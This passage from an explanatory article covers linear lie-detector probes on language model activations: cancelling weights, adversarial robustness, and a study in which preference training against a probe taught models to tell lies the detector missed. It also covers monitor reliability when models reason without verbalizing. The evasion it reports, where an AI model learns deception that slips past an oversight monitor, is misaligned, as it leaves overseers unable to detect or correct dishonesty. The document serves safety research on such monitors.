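Goh's mixtures don't exactly match cancelling weights. Goh built them from singular vectors of the data, which are uncorrelated with each other. A direction uncorrelated with the useful feature can't subtract noise from it, so the useless direction in each mixture behaves more like a noise-fitted weight.

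In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow such mixtures but said that their experiments rule them out. They had slightly altered images so that a standard classifier put each one in a wrong class, then relabelled the images with those wrong classes and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. If the alterations had changed only a useless ingredient, the new classifier would have learned to associate the informative features with the wrong classes and would have failed.

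That reasoning doesn't rule out cancelling weights. Suppose we move every data point in the worked example a distance of 1 along the fitted probe's weights, towards the other class, then swap the labels and refit. The new weights are proportional to (1, −1.15) and reach an AUROC of 0.96 on the original data, even though the relabelled class means differ in the wrong direction along x₁. So a classifier that depends on cancellation could produce the same result as one that uses fragile but informative features.

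Other work suggests that some adversarial examples have a different cause. Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that did not fool other models and contained no features a new classifier could learn from, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes examples that use fragile features from those that result from blind spots in a particular set of weights. Noise-fitted weights, which differ from one training sample to the next, would produce such blind spots, but cancelling weights estimated from enough data should not.

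Applying any of this to a lie detector also requires assuming that an adversary can move activations freely. Someone who writes text for a language model can move them only in ways the model's computation allows. If a change in formality always moves x₁ and x₂ together, it barely shifts the fitted probe's score, so the cancelling weight protects against that kind of pressure.

### Lie detectors in preference training

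Researchers have shown that optimization against a probe can evade it. Developers have more use for evidence about when this happens in ordinary training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers that raters prefer. Their simulated raters preferred a lie to a truthful answer unless a lie detector flagged the lie. An undetected lie had a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

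The detector was a logistic regression probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of DolusChat, their collection of about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. They compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model generates its own answers during training and learns from their rewards. In DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of answers. The table gives three of their trained models:

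| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers. The rate rose to more than 85% with GRPO when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies, but stayed below 25% with DPO at realistic detection rates.

With GRPO, the strength of the penalty for drifting from an honest reference model also made a large difference when the detector caught about 70% of lies. A strong penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

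The rewards imply that the deceptive GRPO models had learned to tell lies that the detector tended to miss. If a detector catches a share p of lies, a lie told without regard to the detector earns 2 − 3p on average, which exceeds the reward for telling the truth only if p is below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, such a lie would earn −0.1.

Many of these lies scored below the threshold but still well above truthful answers. In the GRPO model trained with the 57% detector, a lower threshold would have caught many of them but also caused more false alarms.

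### Do these results implicate cancelling weights?

Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training, so the evasion came entirely from the text of the answers. A change in how the model represents deception, which is a common worry about training against a probe, can't explain these results.

The detector's narrow training data are a simpler explanation than cancelling weights. It learned from one collection of prewritten answers, and Cundy and Gleave found that it relied partly on syntax, a spurious cue. Even without adversarial pressure, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses the other 43%, so a model can succeed by telling more lies of the kind it already misses.

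Cancelling weights may still have contributed. Researchers could test this by splitting each evasive lie's score into the part from δ and the part from the component orthogonal to δ. If these lies score as high as other lies along δ and score lower only on the orthogonal component, that component is responsible for the evasion. Refitting the probe on a separate dataset would then help distinguish cancelling weights from weights fitted to noise. If the lies also score low along δ, a difference-of-means probe would probably miss them too.

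No published study appears to compare difference-of-means and logistic regression probes under adversarial pressure in a way that isolates the cause of any difference in robustness. The closest is *Latent Undertow* (2026), which tested five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary typos in the text. Probes that read several token positions were usually more robust than those that read only one, while a more complex classifier at a single position didn't help. When typos were spread throughout the text, reading several positions no longer helped consistently. The result suggests that a probe's inputs can matter more than its classifier, but it provides little evidence about cancelling weights, since a fitted probe of any of these kinds can learn them.

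A fair comparison must also account for accuracy on ordinary data. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a high detection rate was one of the main factors that kept models honest. Switching to δ for its larger margin could therefore make models less honest if it lowers the detection rate, as it would in the worked example.

### What developers say about relying on activation monitors

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organization FAR.AI, consider lie detectors safest in preference training when they catch more than 90% of lies on relevant data. They also recommend a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model, training methods with little exploration, and a separate monitor that is not used in training, to check for evasion.

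AI companies have a growing reason to use activation monitors despite their weaknesses. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is increasingly concerned that monitoring models' outputs and written reasoning may become less effective, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

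Some tools translate activations into text instead of reading them with a linear probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method, which trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method needs no labelled lies, so it avoids fitting weights to a narrow set of them. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they need to be checked by other methods.

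The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.
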